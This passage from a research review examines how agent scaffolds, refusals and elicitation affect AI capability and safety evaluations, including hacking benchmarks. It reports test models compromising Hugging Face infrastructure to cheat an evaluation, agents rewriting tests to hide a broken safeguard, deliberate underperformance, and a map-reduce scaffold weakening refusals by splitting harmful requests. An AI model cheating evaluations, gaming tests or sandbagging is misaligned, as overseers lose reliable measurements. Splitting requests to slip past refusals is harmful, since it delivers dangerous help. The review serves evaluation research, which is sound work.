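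The study covers mostly Claude models, and its high-stakes scenarios were designed to bring out harmful effects, so these rates do not estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. The study does show that memory can greatly change an agent's behavior even when its weights stay the same. An agent could therefore be riskier to deploy with a memory even if it solves fewer hacking tasks with one.

### A safety loss from missing answer options

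Sometimes the model is answering a different question. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112 after exclusions. The questions came from four benchmarks, on social bias, common misconceptions, agreement with the user's opinions (sycophancy), and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered in four configurations:

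- directly, with no scaffold (75.9% of responses counted as safe)
- in a ReAct loop (75.1%)
- with a second copy of the model criticising the first answer (75.0%)
- in a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, has separate workers answer them and combines the results (68.6%)

Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). But three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split the question. In a sample of 150 runs, 75 of the original questions included options, but at most five of the inputs to any one worker included them. So the workers wrote open-ended answers, and the last step had to match those answers to options the workers had not seen.

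Gringras then put the options back into the workers' prompts and reran 200 of the bias and misconception questions on five models.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
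| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Summed over the five models, restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, which may have helped too. The missing options are still the most likely cause of much of the drop, at least on these two benchmarks.

Answer format also matters even when the scaffold stays the same. On matched sycophancy questions, models gave an independent answer 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

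Map-reduce did appear to change willingness on the refusal benchmark, which has no answer options for the scaffold to drop. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe requests when asked directly and 83.2% in the map-reduce scaffold, possibly because a fragment of a harmful request can look harmless to the worker that receives it. The same scaffold can therefore lower one safety score by garbling the question and another by weakening refusals.

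### Telling refusal from inability

The simplest check is to count refusals and report them separately from failed attempts. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its model judge to count a reply as a refusal if it gives safety warnings and withholds the harmful content, and as compliance if it expresses concern but then provides the content. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" can misclassify both kinds of reply. Gringras found that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings that a model judge had scored.

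An agent can look either safe or incapable if its refusals aren't counted. In another memory experiment, Liang and colleagues tested whether agents would hide a broken security safeguard by rewriting the test that had caught it. Fable 5 never did so in 600 sessions when its memory was a raw transcript, but a safety classifier had ended 90.7% of those sessions with a refusal. GPT-5.6 declined to finish more than 96% of its ImpossibleBench runs, which left too few completed runs to compare.

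Developers can also test a helpful-only model, a version trained or modified not to refuse. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* covers tests on several helpful-only versions of the model and on versions with safety training. If a new scaffold part lowers the released model's score but not the helpful-only model's, refusals probably explain the drop. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two versions have different weights and may differ in skill. Some supposedly unrestricted models also still refuse.

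Removing refusals also makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced cyber refusals, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

Testers without access to a helpful-only model can use harmless tasks that need the same skills. For a hacking agent, these might be long debugging tasks with the same tools and a similar success rate. If a reasoning prompt lowers the hacking score by 20 points and leaves the debugging score unchanged, the agent has probably become less willing. If both scores fall equally, the prompt has more likely made the agent less able. Gringras included a similar control, 500 factual questions about AI, and found that no scaffold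 significantly lowered any model's accuracy on them. But recalling facts is a different skill from resisting bias, so this control can rule out only a general loss of ability.

Reading transcripts can reveal causes that scores and refusal counts don't show. Gringras inspected raw responses and found a bug in the answer-matching code that had created a false gap of 48 points. Transcripts are less reliable for detecting deliberate underperformance, because a model may fail on purpose without writing that it is doing so.

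### Results before and after mitigations

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, propose that developers publish both kinds of result. Mitigations here are measures such as training a model to refuse and filtering what goes in and out. A test before mitigations estimates what someone could do with unrestricted access, and a test afterwards estimates what they could do with the released product. The two results together support different decisions:

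| Dangerous ability before mitigations | Refusals after mitigations | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Consistent | Probably release the model, including its weights |
| None found | Weak | Possibly release it, but improve the safeguards before releasing a more capable model |
| Found | Consistent | Possibly offer restricted access, while keeping the weights secret and secure |
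| Found | Weak | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Even the result before mitigations is only a lower bound on the risk, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge.

The same pairing works for a scaffold ablation. The reasoning prompt discussed earlier lowered the released agent's score from 45% to 24%, so it makes that agent less likely to complete a hacking task, which is useful to know when deploying it. But if a helpful-only version of the model scored 50% without the prompt and 54% with it, the released agent's drop would be no reason to lower the estimate of what the model could do for an attacker who gets around the refusals, for instance by fine-tuning the model or stealing its weights.

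*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, keeps the measures separate for a similar reason. A single combined score would hide cases where a model knows hazardous facts but refuses to share them, or refuses most requests but gives usable help on the few it answers.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found that few developers tested both versions. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with mitigations, and Anthropic reported results only for a "low-refusal" version, without saying how often it refused. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they had no access to other versions.

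The result before mitigations is now also relevant to some legitimate customers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security specialists a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual system-level cyber guardrails, and a specialised model trained to refuse fewer high-risk requests. If the public model scores low because it refuses requests, its score would be a poor guide to what the system can do for these specialists.

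## How much do agent scores depend on the scaffold?

Estimates of how much the scaffold changes a model's score on the same tasks range from no measurable difference to almost 50 percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from programming and office-assistant tasks rather than dangerous ones, but it gives a tester some idea of how large a drop is normal when the scaffold changes.

### A 28-point gap on GAIA

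The comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA is the most carefully planned evidence that scaffolds matter a great deal. Starace published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data, which made it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. He used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next. The gaps were mostly larger on the harder questions:

| Model, Level 2 | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap without faulty runs | Gap with faulty runs as failures |
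|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 6 points |

The last two columns differ because of a software fault. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. The error tended to occur when an agent tried to open a web page whose address was no longer in the agent's shortened history. The fault ended 314 runs, all with Claude models and none in ReAct.

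Starace therefore analysed three slices of the data. The primary slice counts every lost run as a failure. The robust slice leaves out the runs that the fault ended. The percentages in the table come from the robust slice. The intersection slice keeps only the questions that every combination of model and scaffold completed at least once, and its results were close to those of the primary slice.

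For Opus, the choice of slice doubles the gap. Using the robust slice means assuming that Opus would have done as well on the lost runs as on the others, but the lost runs may have involved harder questions, since their histories had grown long enough to need shortening. The gap would be 14 points if Opus had failed all 43 of the Planner-Actor-Rater runs that the fault ended, and 31 points if it had solved them all. The headline figure of 28 is near the top of that range.

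We also can't attribute the whole gap to planning or the extra roles, because ReAct had a web browser instead of a web search. Opus did about equally well in the two structured scaffolds, so nearly all of the gap is between them and ReAct. ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt on Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 in the other scaffolds. Browsing probably takes several actions where a search takes one, which might explain part of the loss.

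The evidence from Haiku is cleaner because its largest gap is between the two scaffolds with identical tools. On Level 1, Haiku scored 45.9% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 22.6% with planner-then-executor, and the fault ended only 13 of those 318 runs. Yet planner-then-executor was the best of the three scaffolds for Gemini.

Starace intended to leave the models' reasoning mode on but switched it off because the cost was unpredictable. This may have widened the gaps. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan supplies some of the reasoning the model would otherwise do by itself, so planning scaffolds probably look more useful when reasoning is off.

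He also predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. On Level 1, the robust slice fits this prediction within the Claude family, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Part of that pattern may be a ceiling effect, since Opus scored above 80% in all three scaffolds. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The effect of the scaffold differed significantly between models (p < 0.0001 in every slice), but the differences did not follow the predicted order.

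### Leaderboard results at a given price

In a broader but less controlled study, Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks, usually in more than one scaffold. Most of the scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, so in a simple regression a scaffold could look good only because its benchmark is easy. To avoid this, they first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

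This finding is about performance at a given price. Better models tend to cost more, so the cost term absorbs some of the advantage that would otherwise be attributed to the model. The finding does not show that scaffolds would explain more of the variation in accuracy if cost were not a constraint, which is the case that matters for a well-funded attacker.

The direction of the effect also varied. On GAIA, switching from the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold to one built for research questions made some models more accurate and others less accurate. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code was consistently cheaper and more accurate.

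The leaderboard also contains some of the largest recorded gaps between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites the leaderboard's results on 50 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for repairing software, and 34% in the general-purpose scaffold, where the model takes every action by writing Python code. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by almost 48 points.

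Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model when frontier models of similar strength work on long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that scaffold to Claude Code. But the argument depends heavily on the models being similar in strength. Scores for near-equal models will differ little, so the effect of almost any change to the scaffold will look large by comparison.

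### Small differences between coding scaffolds

METR wanted to know whether its simple scaffolds were causing it to underestimate models, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI had put into Claude Code and Codex. It measured the time horizons of two models in both kinds of scaffold, then recalculated the horizons on many resamples of the results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

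These percentages are evidence about which scaffold is ahead, but they don't measure the size of the lead. A moderate difference could still exist in either direction. METR also thought that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might moderately improve the commercial scaffolds. Their designers built them mainly for people who check the work in progress, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help even though no user was present.

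*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% depending on the scaffold, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. The largest difference was 8 points, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18. Token use appeared to differ greatly, with Qwen using about 28,000 tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Goose and 1.1 million in one called OpenCode.

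Part of that 40-fold difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens, which the paper lists as a possible cause. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few to include the instructions and history that a model normally processes again at each step.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. It repeated many of the model-scaffold combinations to see how much scores vary when nothing changes, which neither of the comparisons above did. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for agents to fix.

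On the 45 hardest tasks, the median disagreement between two runs was 13% of tasks when they used the same scaffold, 13% when they used different scaffolds, and 26% when they used different models. So changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as running the agent again.

A larger set of 445 tasks allowed a more precise comparison. Averaged over four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, so sending about twenty times as much of this text made almost no difference to the average score on these tasks.

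Liu and Han also ran a few ablations inside Claude Code. Claude Opus 5's score stayed within one task of normal whether they removed the file-editing tools, removed the command line, or used a version of the scaffold from a year earlier. Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but a capable model could evidently work around the loss of a major tool.

The exceptions were particular pairings of model and scaffold. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The Qwen gap probably arose because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, does not ask the model to continue when a reply hits the maximum length. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended this way, and all but one failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146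 attempts (p = 0.076), which supports this explanation but does not settle it.

### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

Other researchers have run or collected results for many combinations of models and scaffolds and estimated how much each contributes to the variation in scores. In Exgentic, one of the broader attempts, Bandel and colleagues ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, without adapting the designs to each benchmark. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), when Exgentic compared closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the agent design did, although the design still mattered for any given model.

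Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied a method that psychologists use to separate the ability of people from the difficulty of test questions. Here the test-taker is an agent, and its ability is the sum of three parts:

log-odds of solving a task = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty of the task.

The pair term is whatever the model and the scaffold do not explain separately. It captures a scaffold that suits one model unusually well, but also random variation between runs and differences between versions with the same name. Bulut fitted this equation to public leaderboards for two programming benchmarks and split the variance in ability into shares:

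| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs with overlapping models and scaffolds | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable. Of the 111 models on that leaderboard, 93 appear in only one scaffold, so we cannot tell whether an agent using one of them did well because of its model or its scaffold. The second row keeps only models that appear in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that appear with at least two models. That leaves ten of each, so the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The Terminal-Bench estimate is more precise, at 4% to 14%.

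Scaffolds account for only 8% of the variance, but they can still have a large effect on a score. On Terminal-Bench, an agent that solves a given task half the time would solve it about 62% of the time in a scaffold one standard deviation better, and about 82% of the time with a model one standard deviation better. The 12-point gain from the better scaffold would be enough to move some models over a capability threshold.

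Bulut cautions that these leaderboards cannot establish causes, because the teams that submit results choose their models and scaffolds together.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of models compared. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed the same SWE-bench leaderboard as Bulut and found that scores typically span 15.6 points when the same model is used with different scaffolds, and 12.0 points when the same scaffold is used with different models. By that measure, scaffolds look slightly more important. But teams probably tend to test a scaffold with a few good models available at the time, whereas Bulut's shares cover all the models submitted over several years, including very weak ones. The typical spread across scaffolds also includes noise, since repeated submissions of the same model and scaffold had a median range of 5.4 points.

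The size of the gap depends on which scaffolds are compared. Liu and Han compared finished products that all let the model inspect and edit a set of files, and found small differences. But Sonnet 4.5 scored 34 points lower with a general scaffold than with one designed for software repair. Some very large gaps come from how well a scaffold is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng, Han and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

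The scaffold may matter more on tasks where the agent depends on it for feedback. An agent repairing software can run the program and see what breaks in any scaffold, but when an agent browses the web, the scaffold controls how much of each page the model sees. This would fit the small differences among coding scaffolds and the large ones on GAIA, and it resembles the proposal by Chacko and colleagues that good feedback can replace written guidance. However, the 34-point loss on programming tasks means that good feedback cannot be the whole explanation.

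Researchers also differ in whether they account for cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference that chance could easily explain. But each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Comparing only pass rates would make the two scaffolds look roughly equal, while controlling for price, as Gundlach and colleagues do, would favour OpenCode.

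How much the scaffold matters can also depend on whether reasoning is on. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hard tasks, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds. These differences could be chance with only 45 tasks, but they are another reason not to assume that the GAIA gaps would be the same with reasoning on.

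The closest comparisons to a scaffold ablation on a dangerous task hold the model fixed and give it the same tools and a generous token budget. In these comparisons, differences of a few points are common and often indistinguishable from noise. Much larger differences also occur, such as Haiku's 23-point loss.

### Rankings and individual tasks

Evaluators sometimes care less about a model's score than about whether it is more capable than its predecessor. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well two scaffolds agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks. Their measure is 1 if the scaffolds always produce the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With n tasks, it is

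agreement = [V(model) + V(model × task)/n] / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold) + V(rest)/n],

where each V is a variance on the log-odds scale. V(model) measures how much models differ in general, V(model × task) how much certain tasks favour certain models, and V(model × scaffold) how much certain scaffolds do. V(rest) covers everything else, including chance. As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by n shrink towards zero and the formula approaches

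V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)].

On nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where agents use websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where they run research code. This again fits the idea that scaffolds matter less when the environment gives good feedback. But each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

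Gundlach and colleagues found that models' ranking on CORE-Bench Hard tended to reverse when they moved from the benchmark's own scaffold to Claude Code, which seems to contradict the high figure for that benchmark. The leaderboard's Claude Code results are for Claude models, so the comparison probably covers only a few similar models, whose order can easily change with a difference of a few points. Hardy and colleagues used 34 models and model settings, whose abilities differ much more.

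Testing more tasks does little to raise low agreement. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding an unlimited number of similar ones would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. The uncertainty comes from the small number of scaffolds, so a tester ranking models needs to try more of them.

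Absolute scores can mislead even when agreement is high. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by 20 points doesn't change the ranking or the formula's result, but it could put every model below a capability threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

Scaffolds can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score. For example, an agent might solve tasks 1 to 5 out of ten in one scaffold and tasks 4 to 8 in another. It would score 50% both times but solve eight different tasks in total. Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that results on individual tasks depend more on the scaffold than on the model. They could not tell whether scaffolds or models made more difference to the average score.

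*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* offers a similar hint. OpenHands and OpenCode had the same overall pass rates, but on tasks that involved writing new programs, OpenHands succeeded in 69% of attempts and OpenCode in 38%. There were only eight such tasks.

Liu and Han's repeated runs are a reason to be cautious about such patterns. In two runs with the Qwen models, two scaffolds' results differed both times on twelve tasks. The same scaffold did better both times on five of these tasks, and the better scaffold changed on the other seven, so there was no sign that either scaffold had a set of tasks on which it reliably did better.

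### Do models do best in the scaffolds they were trained with?

Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard. They speculate that Anthropic may train Claude in Claude Code and also adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, but they say they cannot tell from their data whether this happens.

Experiments with smaller models show that an unfamiliar scaffold can lower a model's score. *CoTrace* (2026) improved a model and a scaffold together. In an outside scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, the original model fixed 34.7% of a set of software faults, while a version trained on examples fixed only 24.7%. The trained version fixed 35.0% in the scaffold developed alongside it. A tester who used only mini-SWE-agent would have concluded that training had made the model worse. Much of the apparent loss came from runs that ended without producing a fix,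 of which there were 155 in mini-SWE-agent and 64 in the matching scaffold.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a 9-billion-parameter model. The tools were repeatedly adapted to the model during training, and removing them afterwards lowered its score by up to 7.7 points. Liu and Han also cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, in which models trained on records from one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower in another, while the scores of models without this training varied far less.

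Training a model in several scaffolds may not stop its scores from depending on the scaffold. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on runs from four scaffolds. Average scores in those scaffolds rose by less than one point, and there was no significant gain in a fifth that was not used in training. The differences between scaffolds were much larger. Averaged over the versions of the model, success ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. The result may not generalize to frontier models, which get far more training and start from much higher scores.

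A scaffold can also be fitted to a model without changing the model's weights. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) automatically built scaffolds for defensive security agents. A scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. The same scaffold raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, but one built for Gemma raised it by 32.2. This is the evidence on matching that is closest to hacking, and it shows how a tester could lower a model's score by using a scaffold that works well for a different model.

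The evidence for the leading commercial models is weaker and more mixed. Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold, but METR found that Claude Code gave the same model no advantage on METR's own tasks. Liu and Han gave Claude Code favourable conditions by testing Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own interface. The model solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Claude Code led by about two points on a larger set, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

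None of these tests can isolate the effect of training. That would take two versions of the same frontier model, one trained in the developer's scaffold and one not, which only the developer could make. METR points out that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might gain more from Codex than the general version METR tested, but doubts that this would more than double the time horizon.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that if a model and its scaffold depend heavily on each other, a thief who takes only the weights would not get the model's full performance. That protection may not last long, because the process in *Reinforcement Building* needed only a few hundred training episodes to build a scaffold for a given model, and a capable thief could do the same.

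## How far have early tests underestimated what models can do?

In the clearest early case, one model went from solving 30% of a set of hacking tasks to 83% after researchers improved its scaffold, which had been very poor. In the best-documented cases where testers began with a well-trained model and a sound scaffold, further work added between 8 and 29 points. Many headline comparisons also switch to a newer model, so the elicitation gap accounts for only part of the rise.

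### Gains measured in training compute

By 2023, researchers had published many ways to improve a finished model, but each had its own benchmark and the gains were hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Let P(C) be the performance of a model trained with computing power C, and P*(C) its performance with the improvement added. Then find the larger amount C′ at which an unimproved model would do equally well:

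P(C′) = P*(C), and compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools helped Toolformer more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

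Most of the improvements they surveyed were worth more than a factor of 5. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people can afford these improvements than can afford to train a frontier model. Running costs varied more widely. An agent scaffold called LATS was worth more than a factor of 10 on a programming benchmark, but cost about 80 times as much to run as a simple prompt.

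These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and put little confidence in any single estimate. Most of their results came from papers introducing a technique, which tend to feature benchmarks where it works. Unlike more training, which helps with nearly everything, a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

### METR's measurement on 195 tasks

METR measured such gains directly in 2024. Its 195 tasks included programming, repairing servers and answering questions with web research. Only a few involved hacking, and METR did not intend the set as a dangerous-capability test. Each agent had a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by that point.

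| Agent | Tasks solved (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same release, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

The rise from 5% to 30% came from OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions. This rise was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

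The last 8 points came from METR, which improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on almost 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The gain was not statistically significant. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 16.5 points, so the data are compatible with no gain or a fairly large one.

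METR also tried two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. METR took this as a sign that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident.

METR tentatively concluded that dramatic further gains are hard to get once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to work as an agent, but it gave several reasons for doubt. The measured gaps could be too large, because METR had favoured tasks that its agents sometimes solved and had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4. They could also be too small. OpenAI had probably not optimised the model for dangerous tasks, so easier gains might remain on those tasks. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited public service, and it had not tried some obvious techniques,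 such as training on human demonstrations. It expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

### From 24 tasks to 81 on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag hacking tasks from a practice site for high-school students. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks and suggested that its hacking ability was low. That December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) that their agents solved 81 of 85. They concluded that earlier studies had missed much of what models could do.

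The two results differ in model, scaffold, number of attempts and choice of tasks. Google's later tests help show how much of the gap between them is due to the model. *Gemma 2* (2024), a technical report on a family of open models, includes InterCode-CTF scores for two generations of Gemini and cites Phuong and colleagues for the method.

| Source | Model and scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
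| *Gemma 2* | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28 of 76 (37%) |
| *Gemma 2* | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 of 76 (82%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, original scaffold, one attempt | 26 of 85 (about 30%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, original scaffold, ten attempts | 43 of 85 (about 50%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, early ReAct version | 83% |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o with plans from o1-preview, five attempts | 81 of 85 (95%) |

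Assuming Google's scaffold stayed the same, the newer Gemini raised the score by 45 points. With GPT-4o as the model, switching from the original scaffold to ReAct raised the score by about 53 points. Either change could therefore account for most of the rise from 24 tasks to 81. The two gains can't be added together, because a starting score of about 30% plus both gains would exceed 100%. Google also warns that its scores are not comparable with outside results, because it leaves out tasks that need the internet.

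The original scaffold severely handicapped the model by showing it only the last five exchanges, cutting every output to 500 characters and stopping after ten actions. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. With this scaffold, GPT-4 solved 47% of the tasks and the newer GPT-4o only 30%, so a tester might have concluded that GPT-4o was worse at hacking.

Turtayev and colleagues also reversed improvements to their final agent's scaffold and planner one at a time. With each reversal, the agent solved 2 to 8 fewer tasks. These losses add up to 23 tasks, but the final agent solved 55 more tasks than the original scaffold did. Either the parts can substitute for one another, or most of the gain came from changes that the ablation left in place, such as the longer history and the repeated attempts.

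The 95% partly reflects tuning, because Turtayev and colleagues spent weeks refining the agent on the same tasks they reported. The model may also have seen some of the answers in training. When the team told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though they thought seven of those tasks were easy rather than memorised. If the final agent's 81 successes include all nine, removing them leaves 72 out of 76, still 95%. Memorised answers should also have helped GPT-4o in the original scaffold, so they do not readily explain the rise.

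Turtayev and colleagues cite another case, Project Naptime, in which Google researchers redesigned the agent for two parts of a hacking benchmark from Meta. Scores rose from 5% to 100% on one part and from 24% to 76% on the other.

The gains were much smaller on harder tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34 more InterCode tasks than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but only one more of the 13 tasks in Google's internal suite. Neither model solved any of the 13 challenges based on Hack The Box, a training site for security professionals. A large underestimate on high-school exercises therefore did not mean that the same models could carry out serious attacks.

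### GPT-5 and the XBOW platform

XBOW, a company that sells an automated system for finding security flaws, made a similar argument about a stronger model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, the main reasoning version of GPT-5 did about as well on simulated company networks as its predecessor, o3. It solved none of them unaided in 30 trials each. Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) announced in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that their company's platform had brought out abilities that OpenAI's tests had missed.

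De Moor and Ziegler's baseline, however, was XBOW's platform running a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. Switching the platform to GPT-5 raised the pass rate on XBOW's internal tests from 55% to 79% and nearly doubled the number of live targets the agent broke into in a fixed time. The scaffold stayed the same, so the near-doubling came from changing the model. Measuring what the platform adds to GPT-5 would require running GPT-5 with and without it on the same targets, and de Moor and Ziegler report no such comparison. They also have a commercial reason to credit the platform.

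OpenAI's test found no improvement from o3 to GPT-5, but Pattern Labs, an outside evaluator whose results appear in the same system card, did find one. GPT-5 solved 17 of Pattern Labs' 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The challenges it solved included several that o3 had failed. OpenAI's networks may have been too difficult to show a difference between the models, since both scored close to zero.

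Zero successes in 30 trials also says less than it seems to. If a model has a 9.5% chance of solving a network on each independent attempt, it will still fail all 30 attempts about 5% of the time. With 12 attempts, the number OpenAI uses for its main measure on this test, the same model would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.095)¹² ≈ 0.70.

So the result could not firmly exclude a model that would usually get in if an attacker let it try a dozen times.

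OpenAI had told METR, which was assessing GPT-5's ability to act on its own, that it knew of no elicitation technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. XBOW's comparison doesn't contradict this, because it didn't include a test of GPT-5 without the platform.

### Did early tests miss self-replication?

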